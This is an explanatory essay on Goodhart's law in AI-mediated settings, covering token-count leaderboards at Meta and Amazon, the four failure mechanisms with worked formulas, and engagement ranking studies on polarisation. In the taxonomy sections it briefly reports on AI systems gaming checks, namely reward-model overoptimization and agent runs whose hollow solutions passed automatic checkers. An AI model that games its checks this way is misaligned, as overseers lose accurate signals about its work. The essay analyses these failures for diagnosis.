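# Goodhart's law in the metrics that steer AI-mediated societies

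## What Goodhart's law says and how a dashboard comes to steer

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it is meant to track once people try to raise it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Other writers have since applied it to exam results, hospital stays, citation counts and the training of AI systems. The law matters more as software does more of a society's daily sorting, because software works from numbers. A platform's feed, a regulator's scorecard and a chatbot's training all rely on measures.

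A case from 2026 shows the law on a small scale. Large technology companies wanted their staff to get more useful work done with AI tools. Useful work is hard to count, so internal leaderboards ranked employees by something easy to count, the number of tokens they used. Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes, and OpenAI estimates that each is about four characters long. Employees who wanted a better rank, or feared a poor one, used more tokens, a habit that soon became known as "tokenmaxxing".

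On 6 April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. Munis (2026) retold the report for Fortune in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*. The board tracked token use by more than 85,000 employees, displayed the top 250 and handed out titles such as "Token Legend". Over 30 days the total passed 60 trillion tokens. The top user averaged 281 billion, which would have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees had left AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running for hours to raise their count. The board went down two days after the news broke, with a notice citing the leak of its data.

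On 12 May the Financial Times reported that Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun to track token consumption on leaderboards, according to The Decoder's summary, *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Staff responded by using an in-house tool, MeshClaw, to automate tasks that nobody needed done. Citing the same report, Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, writes that Amazon had told staff that token counts would not figure in performance reviews, but several believed that managers were watching anyway. Later that month Amazon closed one leaderboard, KiroRank, which a group of employees had built to draw attention to what AI could do for their work, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Amazon announced that the board had achieved its aim of getting people to use the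 tools, but employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Some admitted to cheating themselves, one of them after management had complained that they used AI too little.

Nearly all of this comes from unnamed employees who spoke to reporters. Their accounts are good evidence that people padded the count, but they give little indication of how much. Nobody can tell from these reports what share of Meta's 60 trillion tokens went to useful work.

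The case for the leaderboards is better than it first looks. Gil Luria, an analyst who told Roytburg that Amazon's scheme did not sound healthy, also said that most people will not try a new way of working without an incentive. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) reports that May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, conceded that employees can game the count and that some of the usage is worthless, but was content with that. Counting tokens may have worked for a few months if the aim was to get reluctant people to open the tools at all, but it was a poor guide from the start if the aim was better software. Whether a metric has failed depends on its purpose, which companies often leave unstated.

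### Goodhart, Campbell, Strathern and Lucas

Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was referring to regularities that linked the quantity of money to incomes and inflation. Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts that whichever monetary target the British authorities chose soon lost that link, because the choice changed how bankers behaved.

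Most people quote the version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was condensing a remark by Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability the year before. The American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably preceded them all, with versions of his law going back to 1969. He held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor.

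These are three different claims. Goodhart's claim is about a correlation between two quantities, which he says will "tend to" collapse. This can happen without anyone cheating. Strathern's claim is about the worth of a measure. Read literally, it is absolute, which is too strong, since exam results still carry some information in schools that chase them. In her next sentence she is milder, saying that the more a 2.1 (an upper-second-class degree) becomes the expected result, the worse it separates one student from another. Campbell's claim is a matter of degree throughout, and only his includes damage to the underlying process as well as to the number, which is the most worrying part for anyone who steers a society by numbers.

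The economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique supplies one reason why such regularities break. People act on what they expect policy to be, so a relationship that economists estimate under an old policy may not survive a new one. The Money Illusion's *Goodhart’s Law and NGDP targeting* treats Goodhart's law as a humorous riff on this idea and gives a monetary example, in which M2, a broad measure of money, has long moved with total spending but stops doing so once the central bank starts to target it. Lucas's argument applies to any change of policy, not only the adoption of a target, but it requires people who adapt. Goodhart's law also covers cases where nobody adapts. For example, when an algorithm picks the highest of many noisy scores, the option it picks tends to be worse than its score suggests.

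Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that the term is used so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous. Their definition is more useful to a practitioner than any of the slogans. They describe a metric that can improve a system at first, but that people then use so heavily that further optimisation does nothing or does harm.

### A town forum

A town might run an online forum where residents argue about housing, traffic and schools. The town's *goal*, the outcome it wants, is for residents to settle their disputes without lasting hostility. Server logs don't record that, but they do record the share of discussions in which nobody reports a post as abusive. The town can use this share as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The proxy becomes a *metric* when the town uses it to make decisions, such as which rule should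 sort discussions on the front page. A *dashboard* is a set of metrics that the town watches together and uses to adjust the forum. It might include the share of discussions without abuse reports, the number of people posting and the number of replies between neighbourhoods.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly anyone searches, selects or alters the options to raise a metric. A town applies a little when it compares two sorting rules and keeps the higher scorer. It applies a great deal when it generates ten thousand rules and keeps the top scorer, or when it pays its moderators by the report-free share.

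Suppose the share rises because moderators now lock every heated discussion within minutes, while the neighbours dislike each other as much as before. This is a *Goodhart failure*, because optimising the metric has broken its link to the goal. If the share had risen because a software fault disabled the report button, that would be a measurement error instead, since nobody's optimising caused it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of Goodhart failure: selecting for noise, leaving the range where the metric tracked the goal, acting on the metric without affecting the goal, and exploitation by other agents.

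A number that the town prints in its annual report but nobody acts on doesn't affect what anyone does. A number steers only if some person or program would have acted differently had it come out differently. Amazon tried to draw this line in guidance for its engineers published in October 2026. The guidance treats token consumption, adoption rates and the volume of code changes as acceptable indicators but harmful targets, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). Yet it also allows staff to use these figures, "with care and judgement", when they think about their careers and their organisation's performance, as The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* notes. That gives engineers a reason to keep their counts up. Infobae found it striking that Amazon declared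 the metric broken and then explained why it would keep using it.

A company cannot turn a target back into an indicator just by announcing the change if employees still believe they are judged by the number. A dashboard's existence was enough to change how one Microsoft engineer worked. The engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they had no interest in topping a leaderboard and padded their usage count only to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". They asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, even though this took ten times as long as looking them up, and had it prototype features they never meant to build.

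### Where optimisation enters

In a society where AI systems decide much of what people see, pressure on a metric comes from three places.

One way a metric can steer is through an algorithm. Training a recommender system or a chatbot on a metric means adjusting its internal settings, step by step, in whatever direction raises the number. A familiar example is a feed that ranks posts by engagement (recorded activity such as clicks, replies and time spent). The training can have side effects that nobody at the company wants or even knows about.

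The organisation around the algorithm also applies pressure, because people in it choose which version to release, who gets a bonus and what to tell investors. Munis reports that Meta had told its staff "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 and had changed its reviews to offer top performers bonuses of 200% or more. Even an unofficial token leaderboard therefore reached people who had a lot at stake. The organisation can also game metrics itself. Fortune (2026) compared the Amazon leaderboard with "benchmaxing", in which companies manipulate the computing set-up used for their AI agents' benchmark tests, and described both as examples of Goodhart's law at different layers of one company.

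Outsiders who want reach or approval include advertisers, campaigners, people who post for a living, governments, and whoever operates AI agents on their behalf. They rarely know the formula, but they can see which posts spread and make more like them. On the town forum, a builder who wants a housing scheme approved might recruit supporters to post courteously in its favour and report every angry reply, so that the objectors' discussions drop in the ranking.

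These pressures reinforce one another. As the sorting rule learns to favour courteous discussions, the builder's supporters learn to sound courteous, and the next round of training uses what they wrote. The forum's managers see the share rise and ask for more of the same, but they cannot tell from the dashboard alone how much of the rise came from residents getting along.

AI lets people game metrics, and steer by them, on a much larger scale. An agent can run pointless prompts all night, long after an employee typing them by hand would have tired. At four characters to a token, the 281 billion tokens used by Meta's top user come to more than a trillion characters, far more than anyone could read, let alone check for usefulness. A team designing sorting rules by hand might test a dozen in a year, while an automated system can generate and score thousands, including odd ones that no designer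 would have thought of or accepted.

Automation also removes people who might object. The Meta and Amazon stories came out because employees told reporters about work they knew to be pointless. A moderator or engineer told to raise a number at the users' expense can argue, refuse or leak. When software does their jobs, that check weakens unless somebody builds a substitute. This is an argument, not a measured effect, and it is limited because people can also use AI to look for signs that a metric has gone wrong.

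### Severe failure

Tokenmaxxing did limited damage, mostly wasted money and time. Every wasted token appeared on a bill, and companies reacted within months. Amazon closed KiroRank in May and, according to heise, moved to "normalised deployments", a metric that tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. Infobae reports that Microsoft gave each division a token budget from July and made a cheaper model the default.

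When a feed slowly raises affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other, no monthly bill alerts society to the change. By the time a survey detects it, friendships, local newspapers or trust in elections may be gone, and restoring the old algorithm may not bring them back.

*G*(*p*) is the state of the goal after an amount *p* of optimisation pressure, and *G*(0) is its state before any pressure is applied. When the metric is a fair proxy, *G* rises at first. It may then reach a *turning point*, beyond which *G* falls while the metric still rises. Just past that point, the town is still better off than when it started and can reverse course with little loss. *Severe failure* means that *G*(*p*) has dropped below *G*(0), or that the damage cannot be undone. The second condition can be met before the first. For example,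 if the forum's most patient residents leave for good, the town cannot undo that loss, even if the remaining discussions are for the moment calmer than they used to be.

After the turning point, someone who is paying attention can still stop before the failure becomes severe. How long they have depends on the metric, how hard people and machines optimize for it, and how soon a slower, more direct measurement of the goal reveals a problem. Anyone who runs or judges such a dashboard therefore needs to know which metrics can safely steer a large population, how far, and for how long.

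## Diagnosing which of four failures is under way

When a metric improves and its goal does not, the right response depends on the cause. A platform needs better measurements if it mistook luck for progress, or less pressure on the metric if it pushed too hard. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the four mechanisms of Goodhart failure regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant then gave them simple formal models and split most of them into subtypes.

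All four failures can occur on a platform that steers by an index of hostility between political groups. Such an index is feasible. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day field experiment on X (formerly Twitter) in which researchers scored posts on eight factors, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. They moved high-scoring posts up or down in participants' feeds and asked participants before and after how they felt about the opposing party.

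Suppose a platform computes a score of this kind for every post, uses the site-wide average as its hostility index, and adjusts the feed to lower it. Every few months it also surveys a sample of users about their feelings toward the other side. This survey is its ground-truth check, a slower and more expensive measurement that is closer to the goal. In the formulas below, higher values are better, so *M* is how much a change to the feed lowers the index, and *G* is how much it lowers actual hostility, both in the same units.

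### Regressional: selecting noise

The platform tests many ranking rules, each on a small random group of users, and adopts the one that lowers the index most. Each rule's score combines its real effect with luck, so *M* = *G* + noise. The winning rule probably had both a real effect and good luck.

Take the simplest case, in which real effects and noise both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A rule scores 3. Perhaps its real effect was 3 and it had no luck, or perhaps it had no effect and 3 points of luck. But large deviations are so rare under a bell curve that an even split is about nine times as likely as either of these. The expected real effect is 1.5. In general, for normal distributions,

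E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = μ_G + (*m* − μ_G − μ_N) × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*N*)),

where *N* is the noise and μ_G and μ_N are the two means. The fraction at the end is the shrinkage factor, the share of an unusually high score that is real. Here it is one half. If the platform quadruples the size of each trial, and so cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, the factor rises to 0.8 and a score of 3 is worth 2.4.

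*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same formula for reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. It also concludes that if noise of this kind is the only problem, the goal must keep rising with the metric, only more slowly. A goal that falls while the metric rises therefore points to another mechanism, or to noise with much heavier tails than the bell curve.

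The platform can test for this failure by repeating the winning rule's trial on new users. If luck inflated the first score, the second will drop by roughly the proportion the formula predicts, and later trials will stay near that level. But repeating the trial reveals only errors due to chance. If the index consistently misreads sarcasm as friendliness, a rule that encourages sarcasm will score well every time, and only a measurement with different errors, such as the survey, will reveal the problem.

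If the platform tested all the rules equally well, it should still pick the one with the best score, but expect a smaller effect than that score. If the trials differed in size, it should shrink the scores before comparing them. A rule that scored 2 in a large trial (factor 0.8, expected effect 1.6) beats one that scored 3 in a small trial (factor 0.5, expected effect 1.5).

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an extreme case where this correction, called a Bayes estimate, recovers almost everything. If a fault adds or subtracts 10 points at random and real effects have a variance of 1, a score of 11 almost certainly comes from an effect of 1 and a score of −8 from an effect of 2, so the option with the far lower score is better. The correction works only if the assumed distributions are about right, and a platform testing new kinds of rules can't be sure that they are.

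### Extremal: leaving the range where the link held

The platform now has a rule that works and turns it up. At first the feed demotes insults. To lower the index further it has to demote sharp criticism, and then most talk of politics, until people rarely meet an opponent's case at all and imagine the worst of them. Suppose the true relationship is

*G* = *M* − 0.1*M*².

If the platform has only recorded values of *M* between 0 and 1, a straight line, *G* = 0.9*M*, fits its data to within 0.025, an error too small for any survey to detect. At *M* = 5, the line predicts a gain of 4.5, but the true gain peaks there at 2.5. At *M* = 10, the line predicts 9, but the true gain is zero. At *M* = 12, hostility is 2.4 points worse than when the platform started.

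Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*. The same law held all along, but the platform used too simple a version of it. In machine learning, this often happens when someone fits a straight line or a low-order curve because the higher-order terms are tiny in the available data. Optimisation then moves the system to where those terms dominate.

In a *change of regime*, the relationship between *M* and *G* changes beyond some boundary. For example, *G* might equal *M* up to 4 and *M* − 5 above it, because at that point the angriest users leave for a rival site where nobody argues with them and the index doesn't count what they write. Raising *M* slightly above 4 then turns a gain of 4 into a loss of about 1. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which is related to height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer.

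The distinction matters because more data from the old range would, in principle, reveal the curve in the first case, but no amount would help in the second. *Embedded Agency* notes that the proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimisation, which makes extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure.

The test is to run the same change at several strengths on different random groups and survey each group. A gain that tapers off suggests a curve, and a sudden drop suggests a boundary. Neither would appear under regressional failure, since an extra point of *M* is worth the same at every level.

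The platform should then refit its model and stay inside the range it has surveyed. It can also choose less aggressively by using quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction *f* of a set of options that people already trust on average. If the scores of the trusted options are too high by *c* on average, the expected overestimate for the chosen one is at most *c*/*f*. With *c* = 0.02, this limit is 0.2 for the top 10% and 2 for the top 1%. Somebody still has to decide which options to trust, and *Embedded Agency* says it is unclear where that judgement would come from.

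### Causal: acting on the metric without affecting the goal

So far the platform has chosen among options by their scores, but it can also act directly on whatever produces the score. The link between score and goal may then break even with perfect measurements and modest pressure. *Embedded Agency* compares this to carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three ways this can happen.

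In a *shared-cause intervention*, the platform acts on something that drives both the index and real hostility. In weeks with a lot of political news, for example, people write more hostile posts and also feel more hostile. If the platform caps political news at a low, fixed level, both the index and real hostility may well improve. But the index was informative because both varied with the news. If the news and the separate influences on the index and on hostility all have a variance of 1, the correlation between the index and hostility falls from 0.5 to zero after the cap. The cap may be a good step, but the platform can't use the index to decide on the next one.

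In an *intermediary intervention*, the platform acts on a link in the chain from goal to metric. For example, hostile feelings lead to hostile wording, which raises the index. A tool that rewrites angry drafts in milder language lowers the index, but the people who wrote the drafts may dislike their opponents as much as before.

*Metric manipulation* changes only the number. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters the grades. The platform would do the same by deleting hostile posts after users have read them, shortly before it computes the index.

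Deleting posts early is a harder case because it also changes what people read. In the experiment reported in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), participants whose feeds had hostile posts removed and replaced showed 0.20 standard deviations less partisan animosity than those with an engagement-ranked feed. The difference was 0.25 when such posts were moved down the feed instead. Neither approach differed measurably from a chronological feed. Removal can therefore bring readers a small benefit, but much of it may come from undoing the engagement ranking. These results don't show whether the people who wrote the posts became less hostile, and an index based on posts would fall by far more than the hostility of either readers or writers.

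Causal failure is easy to confuse with regressional failure. In both, the goal rises more slowly than the metric, and *Scaling Laws* predicts that the two will behave alike in its own experiments. They differ in whether somebody selected the high score or produced it. The platform can take communities with the same low index and compare those that were calm without intervention with those it calmed. If surveys find little hostility in the first group and plenty in the second, the platform's action broke the link between the index and hostility. The two groups may differ in other ways, so a randomised trial of the action, judged by the survey, is better evidence.

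The platform has to work out what causes hostility and act on that, because larger trials won't fix this failure. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends writing down a theory of change before adopting a metric. In its example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more and starts awarding marks for questions, and students then ask ones that get in the way of learning.

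### Adversarial: other people exploit the metric

A campaign group wants to spread its message and works out that the feed favours posts with a low hostility score. Nobody pays it to lower the index. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *adversarial misalignment* and regard it as the situation closest to Campbell's law. Their model has two parts, one for the regulator (here the platform) and one for the outside agent:

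*M*_R = *G*_R + *X* and *M*_A = *G*_A × *X*.

The platform's metric is its goal plus something irrelevant, *X*, such as polite phrasing. The campaign selects posts by multiplying its own goal by *X*, because a post is useful to it only if it carries the message and scores well. Suppose users write 1,000 polite posts a day, and 20 of them happen to support the campaign. The campaign adds 500 more, all polite. When the feed next favours polite posts, more than a third of what it picks supports the campaign. Politeness and the campaign's message were unrelated until the platform began to select for politeness.

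In the *cobra effect*, the regulator creates the problem by paying for the metric. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. On the platform, the equivalent is a bonus for volunteer moderators whose groups show the largest fall in hostility. The platform treated the starting level of hostility as fixed, but a moderator can raise it by provoking a few fights in the month before the scheme starts, then collect the bonus when the fights die down. Moderators can also do damage without staging anything, for instance by admitting only newcomers whose past posts scored well. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *non-causal* cobra effect, because the moderator only selects members, which worsens a regressional or extremal failure.

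If the platform freezes its own settings, a gap between the metric and the goal caused by noise or a broken causal link should stay about the same size. A gap caused by people gaming the metric tends to widen as they learn, and it is widest among accounts that gain from reach. A slow extremal effect, such as users drifting away, also grows under frozen settings, but it would not be particularly tied to which accounts profit. To test whether a bonus is causing the gap, the platform can pay it in a random half of groups and survey both halves.

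Withdrawing or redesigning the bonus should end a cobra effect, but it would not stop the campaign, which never received a bonus. The platform can counter the campaign by keeping the formula secret, varying its components at random or setting some of the weights afterwards. Manheim discusses all three methods and warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people see what the system rewards, and that participants may find any of the three unfair.

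### Telling them apart

| Mechanism | What it looks like in the data | Test that separates it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The winner's score drops back when repeated; the goal still rises with the metric, but more slowly | Repeat the trial on new users, with a second measure | Larger trials; shrink scores, then pick the best |
| Extremal: model insufficiency | Gains in the survey taper off, then reverse | Survey groups at several strengths of the same change | Refit the model; stop before the peak |
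| Extremal: change of regime | A good fit, then a sudden jump | As above, in small steps | Cap the metric; keep each step reversible |
| Causal | The link holds where the index is low unprompted and fails where the platform lowered it | Randomise the action and survey the result | Act on the causes of the goal |
| Adversarial: Campbell's case | The gap widens under fixed settings, mostly among those who gain | Freeze the settings; compare accounts by what they gain | Hide, vary or randomise the metric |
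| Adversarial: cobra effect | The gap appears where the platform pays for the metric | Pay a random half of groups | Withdraw or redesign the reward |

Most monitoring tools don't make these distinctions. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns AI models trained for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. A healthy signal stays near 1 and a failing one drifts towards 0 or below. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the mechanism, and the correlation can fall when little is wrong. In the simple model with equal variances, the correlation between *M* and *G* is 0.71 across all rules but only about 0.32 among the top 2% of scorers, even though the index is the same. The top scores are so close together that noise accounts for most of the differences between them. A platform that sees its correlation halve should first check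 whether it has just stopped looking at bad options.

Averages can also hide a failure. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for judging proxy metrics in online experiments, looks for segments of users in which the proxy gives the wrong signal even though it correlates well overall. Breaking down the results also helps identify the mechanism. If the index goes wrong only in groups with paid moderators, the platform can check those groups for gaming, which is a less likely cause if every group shows the same error.

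Another clue is how strongly the platform has optimised the metric. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the mechanisms tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A metric that fails after a few mild adjustments has more likely failed because of noise or a mistaken causal assumption than because it was pushed to an extreme. The order is a rule of thumb not based on measurements, and it may not hold on a large platform, where outsiders could be gaming the feed within days.

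### When two mechanisms act together

Suppose the index is noisy and the true relationship is also curved. Let *T* be what a perfect index would record, and let *M* = *T* + noise and *G* = *T* − 0.1*T*². Both *T* and the noise are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The platform finds a rule that scores 8.

Taking the score at face value gives an expected gain of 8. Allowing only for noise halves it to 4, and allowing only for the curve reduces it to 1.6. Allowing for both gives 4 − 0.1 × (16 + 2) = 2.2, because *T* has an average value of 4 and a remaining variance of 2. The platform can expect more than the 1.6 predicted from the curve alone because a reading of 8 usually meant a real change of about 4, which is short of the peak.

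If the platform diagnoses only the noise, it will build a more accurate index but may keep its target of 8. The next rule to reach that target will actually lower the index by 8, and the gain will be 1.6. The fix for the noise was correct, but it made the outcome worse by letting the platform reach the region where the other mechanism takes over. Old targets therefore need to be reviewed after any improvement to a metric.

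*Scaling Laws* finds a similar mixture in real reward models. As optimisation continues, the true score first lags behind the proxy and later falls. The paper attributes the steady lag mainly to regressional failure and most of the eventual fall to extremal failure. Under some simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model at intervals on fresh human feedback reduces the extremal failure but leaves the regressional lag unchanged. The division between the two failures is an interpretation of a fitted curve, though, and the models tested were too weak for any adversarial strategy to appear.

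### Objections to the taxonomy

The label "adversarial" covers a scheming campaign, a moderator who responds to a bonus, and perhaps people who mean no harm. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* tries to classify how power affects honest feedback but does not settle on one category. People who deceive the powerful on purpose look adversarial, while people who agree more with someone of higher status seem closer to the regressional case.

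Diagnosis is hard partly because "adversarial" describes who breaks the link between a metric and its goal, while the other three labels describe how it breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that agents cause harm through the other mechanisms, by selecting on noise, pushing to extremes or changing causes. It is more useful to ask of every failure both who broke the link and how.

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) later divided failures involving several agents into five modes. Three involve an opponent, who may exploit the victim's model, feed it false or filtered data, or take over the system it runs on. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In accidental steering, agents jointly push a system past a limit that none of them would have reached alone. If three teams at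 the platform each lower the index by 2, and the regime changes at 4, the platform crosses the limit even though no team does so alone. Manheim cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other and raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars, which hiding the formula would not have prevented.

"Regressional" has drawn the opposite complaint, that it isn't what Goodhart meant. He wrote about regularities that collapse, and none collapses in the normal model, where each extra point of *M* brings half a point of *G* at the top of the range just as in the middle. Goodhart's recent work also concerns a different failure, the adversarial one. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a prediction formula fitted to honest data, which people later manipulate at a known cost.

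The complaint is historically right, and Manheim and Garrabrant say themselves that their categories don't match the original discussion. The regressional case is still a useful baseline. A platform that gets half the improvement it expected may be seeing ordinary shrinkage, and it should estimate how much shrinkage to expect before it accuses anyone of gaming the metric.

The meanings of the labels have also drifted. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which sorts cases of AI agents cheating on their tasks, applies the label "extremal" to 2,243 recorded runs in which hollow solutions satisfied an automatic checker. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, many of these look more like metric manipulation, for which the remedy is a checker that tests the substance of the solution, not weaker optimization. Mateusz, in *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, treats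 every Goodhart failure as a mistake about a causal diagram. The mistake can be about structure (which variables affect which), the shape of the effect, or the randomness in it. Causal failure is then a mistake about structure and extremal failure a mistake about shape, but regressional failure becomes a direct path from the action to the metric that bypasses the goal, which is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant would call causal.

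*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) objects that the taxonomy separates cases without fully formalising the problem, and classifies them by the strength of the effect. In related work, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls the law strong when metric and goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the metric, and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. Classifying by strength is a better guide to how much damage to expect, but it helps less in deciding whether to enlarge the trials or cancel the moderators' bonus. The four mechanisms remain useful for that decision, provided whoever makes it reports the test result along with the label.

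One common failure outside these four is the lack of an agreed goal. Manheim points out that both Goodhart and Campbell assumed a coherent goal that people understood. If some of the platform's managers want fewer insults and others want people to dislike each other less, the first group will consider the rewriting tool a success and the second will consider it metric manipulation. More surveys won't settle the disagreement, because the managers first have to agree on what the surveys should ask.

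## Deciding whether an engagement metric is safe to optimise

Most large feeds already optimise engagement. Engagement data costs almost nothing to collect and arrives within seconds, whereas a survey of political hostility takes weeks. But people respond to posts for many reasons, and server logs record only the response. Whether engagement is safe to optimise depends on how often people respond for reasons the platform would welcome, which varies a good deal between cooking videos and posts about elections.

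### From a click to a ranking

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the standard design for picking a feed's few dozen posts out of a huge supply. One neural network represents each user as a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the system shortlists the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each shortlisted post, based on factors such as the time of day, the device and the user's recent activity.

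Platforms usually predict several kinds of engagement at once. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A simple way to get one score per post is to multiply each prediction by a weight and add up the results:

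score = *w*₁ × P(click) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(long view).

The feed then shows the highest scorers first.

Suppose the town forum gives a click a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a long view 5. For one resident, the model predicts a 30% chance of a click on a guide to the new bus timetable, a 1% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a long view, so the guide scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.9. A post that calls opponents of a housing scheme selfish has a 20% chance of a click, an 8% chance of a reply and a 6% chance of a long view. It scores 1.3 and ranks first, although the resident is less likely to open it or to spend long on it. If the town cuts the weight of a reply to 3, the guide scores 0.83 and the post 0.74, so the guide ranks first.

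The resident's reactions then become training data for the next version of the model. Posts near the top get more attention regardless of merit, while posts that nobody saw get no clicks and so look much like unwanted ones in the data. As a result, posts that gain an early lead tend to extend it.

Every signal in the formula captures both what users value and what merely provokes them. People click on a headline because the subject matters to them or because the headline leaves out a fact they want to know. They reply to thank someone or to tell them off. A user who spends two minutes on a post may be enjoying it or writing an angry reply.

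A small model shows when this is harmless. Let *V* be how much a user values a post and *P* how much it provokes them. Engagement is *E* = *V* + *P*, and the post contributes *G* = *V* − *cP* to the goal, where *c* is the harm from one unit of provocation. If *V* and *P* are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of engagement brings on average

(Var(*V*) − *c* × Var(*P*)) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*P*))

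points of the goal. Take *c* = 1. Among hobby posts, value might have a variance of 4 and provocation a variance of 1, which gives 0.6, so ranking by engagement does most of what the platform hopes. Among political posts the variances might be 1 and 2, which gives about −0.33. The noise in the hostility index merely diluted the goal, whereas provocation subtracts from it. In the political case the goal falls from the first push, and there is no turning point to watch for.

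These variances are invented, but anyone with access to a feed and its users can find out which sign applies to each kind of post.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues did roughly this for Twitter. Between 11 and 27 February 2023 they recruited 806 US users through an online work platform. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, which were shown in shuffled order. The researchers used the chronological list as the baseline because it already reflects whom people had chosen to follow.

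The tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger than the baseline tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt angrier (0.27 SD), worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). Readers reported more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether users return.

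People in the audit also said whether they wanted to see tweets like these. They rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the baseline across all tweets, but 0.18 lower for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent rose while users' ratings of political tweets fell. This is the pattern in the small model, with a weakly positive link overall and a negative one for politics. A platform that checked only the average would have concluded that its metric was fine.

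The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and they answered questions about some twenty tweets in a row, which is not how people normally read a feed. Results for the content of the tweets were similar when GPT-4, a language model, did the labelling, so the participants' own politics are less likely to explain the differences in hostility.

Ranking by what people say they want fixes only some of the problems with ranking by engagement. Milli and colleagues simulated it by keeping the ten tweets each person rated highest out of roughly twenty. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's engagement-based feed. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the fall in hostility from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common,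 and readers' feelings about either side did not differ measurably between the two feeds.

People evidently say they value hearing from their own side, so a platform that wants opponents to understand each other can't rely on user ratings alone. Milli and colleagues note that the effect may be peculiar to politics, because an earlier Facebook study found that stated preferences reduced bias towards one's own group when groups were defined by race or religion. The pool also contained only twenty tweets, half of them from the engagement ranking, so it may have held few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not rise. The practical obstacle to using ratings is that platforms rarely have them for most of what they rank.

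### Feeds that changed without moving polarisation

The largest attempts to test whether removing engagement ranking makes people feel better about their opponents found no such effect. If the ranking makes those feelings worse, removing it should help.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some users were given a chronological feed for three months and spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) reports that uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Affective polarisation did not change significantly. A companion experiment that hid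 all reshared posts also found no significant difference in polarisation.

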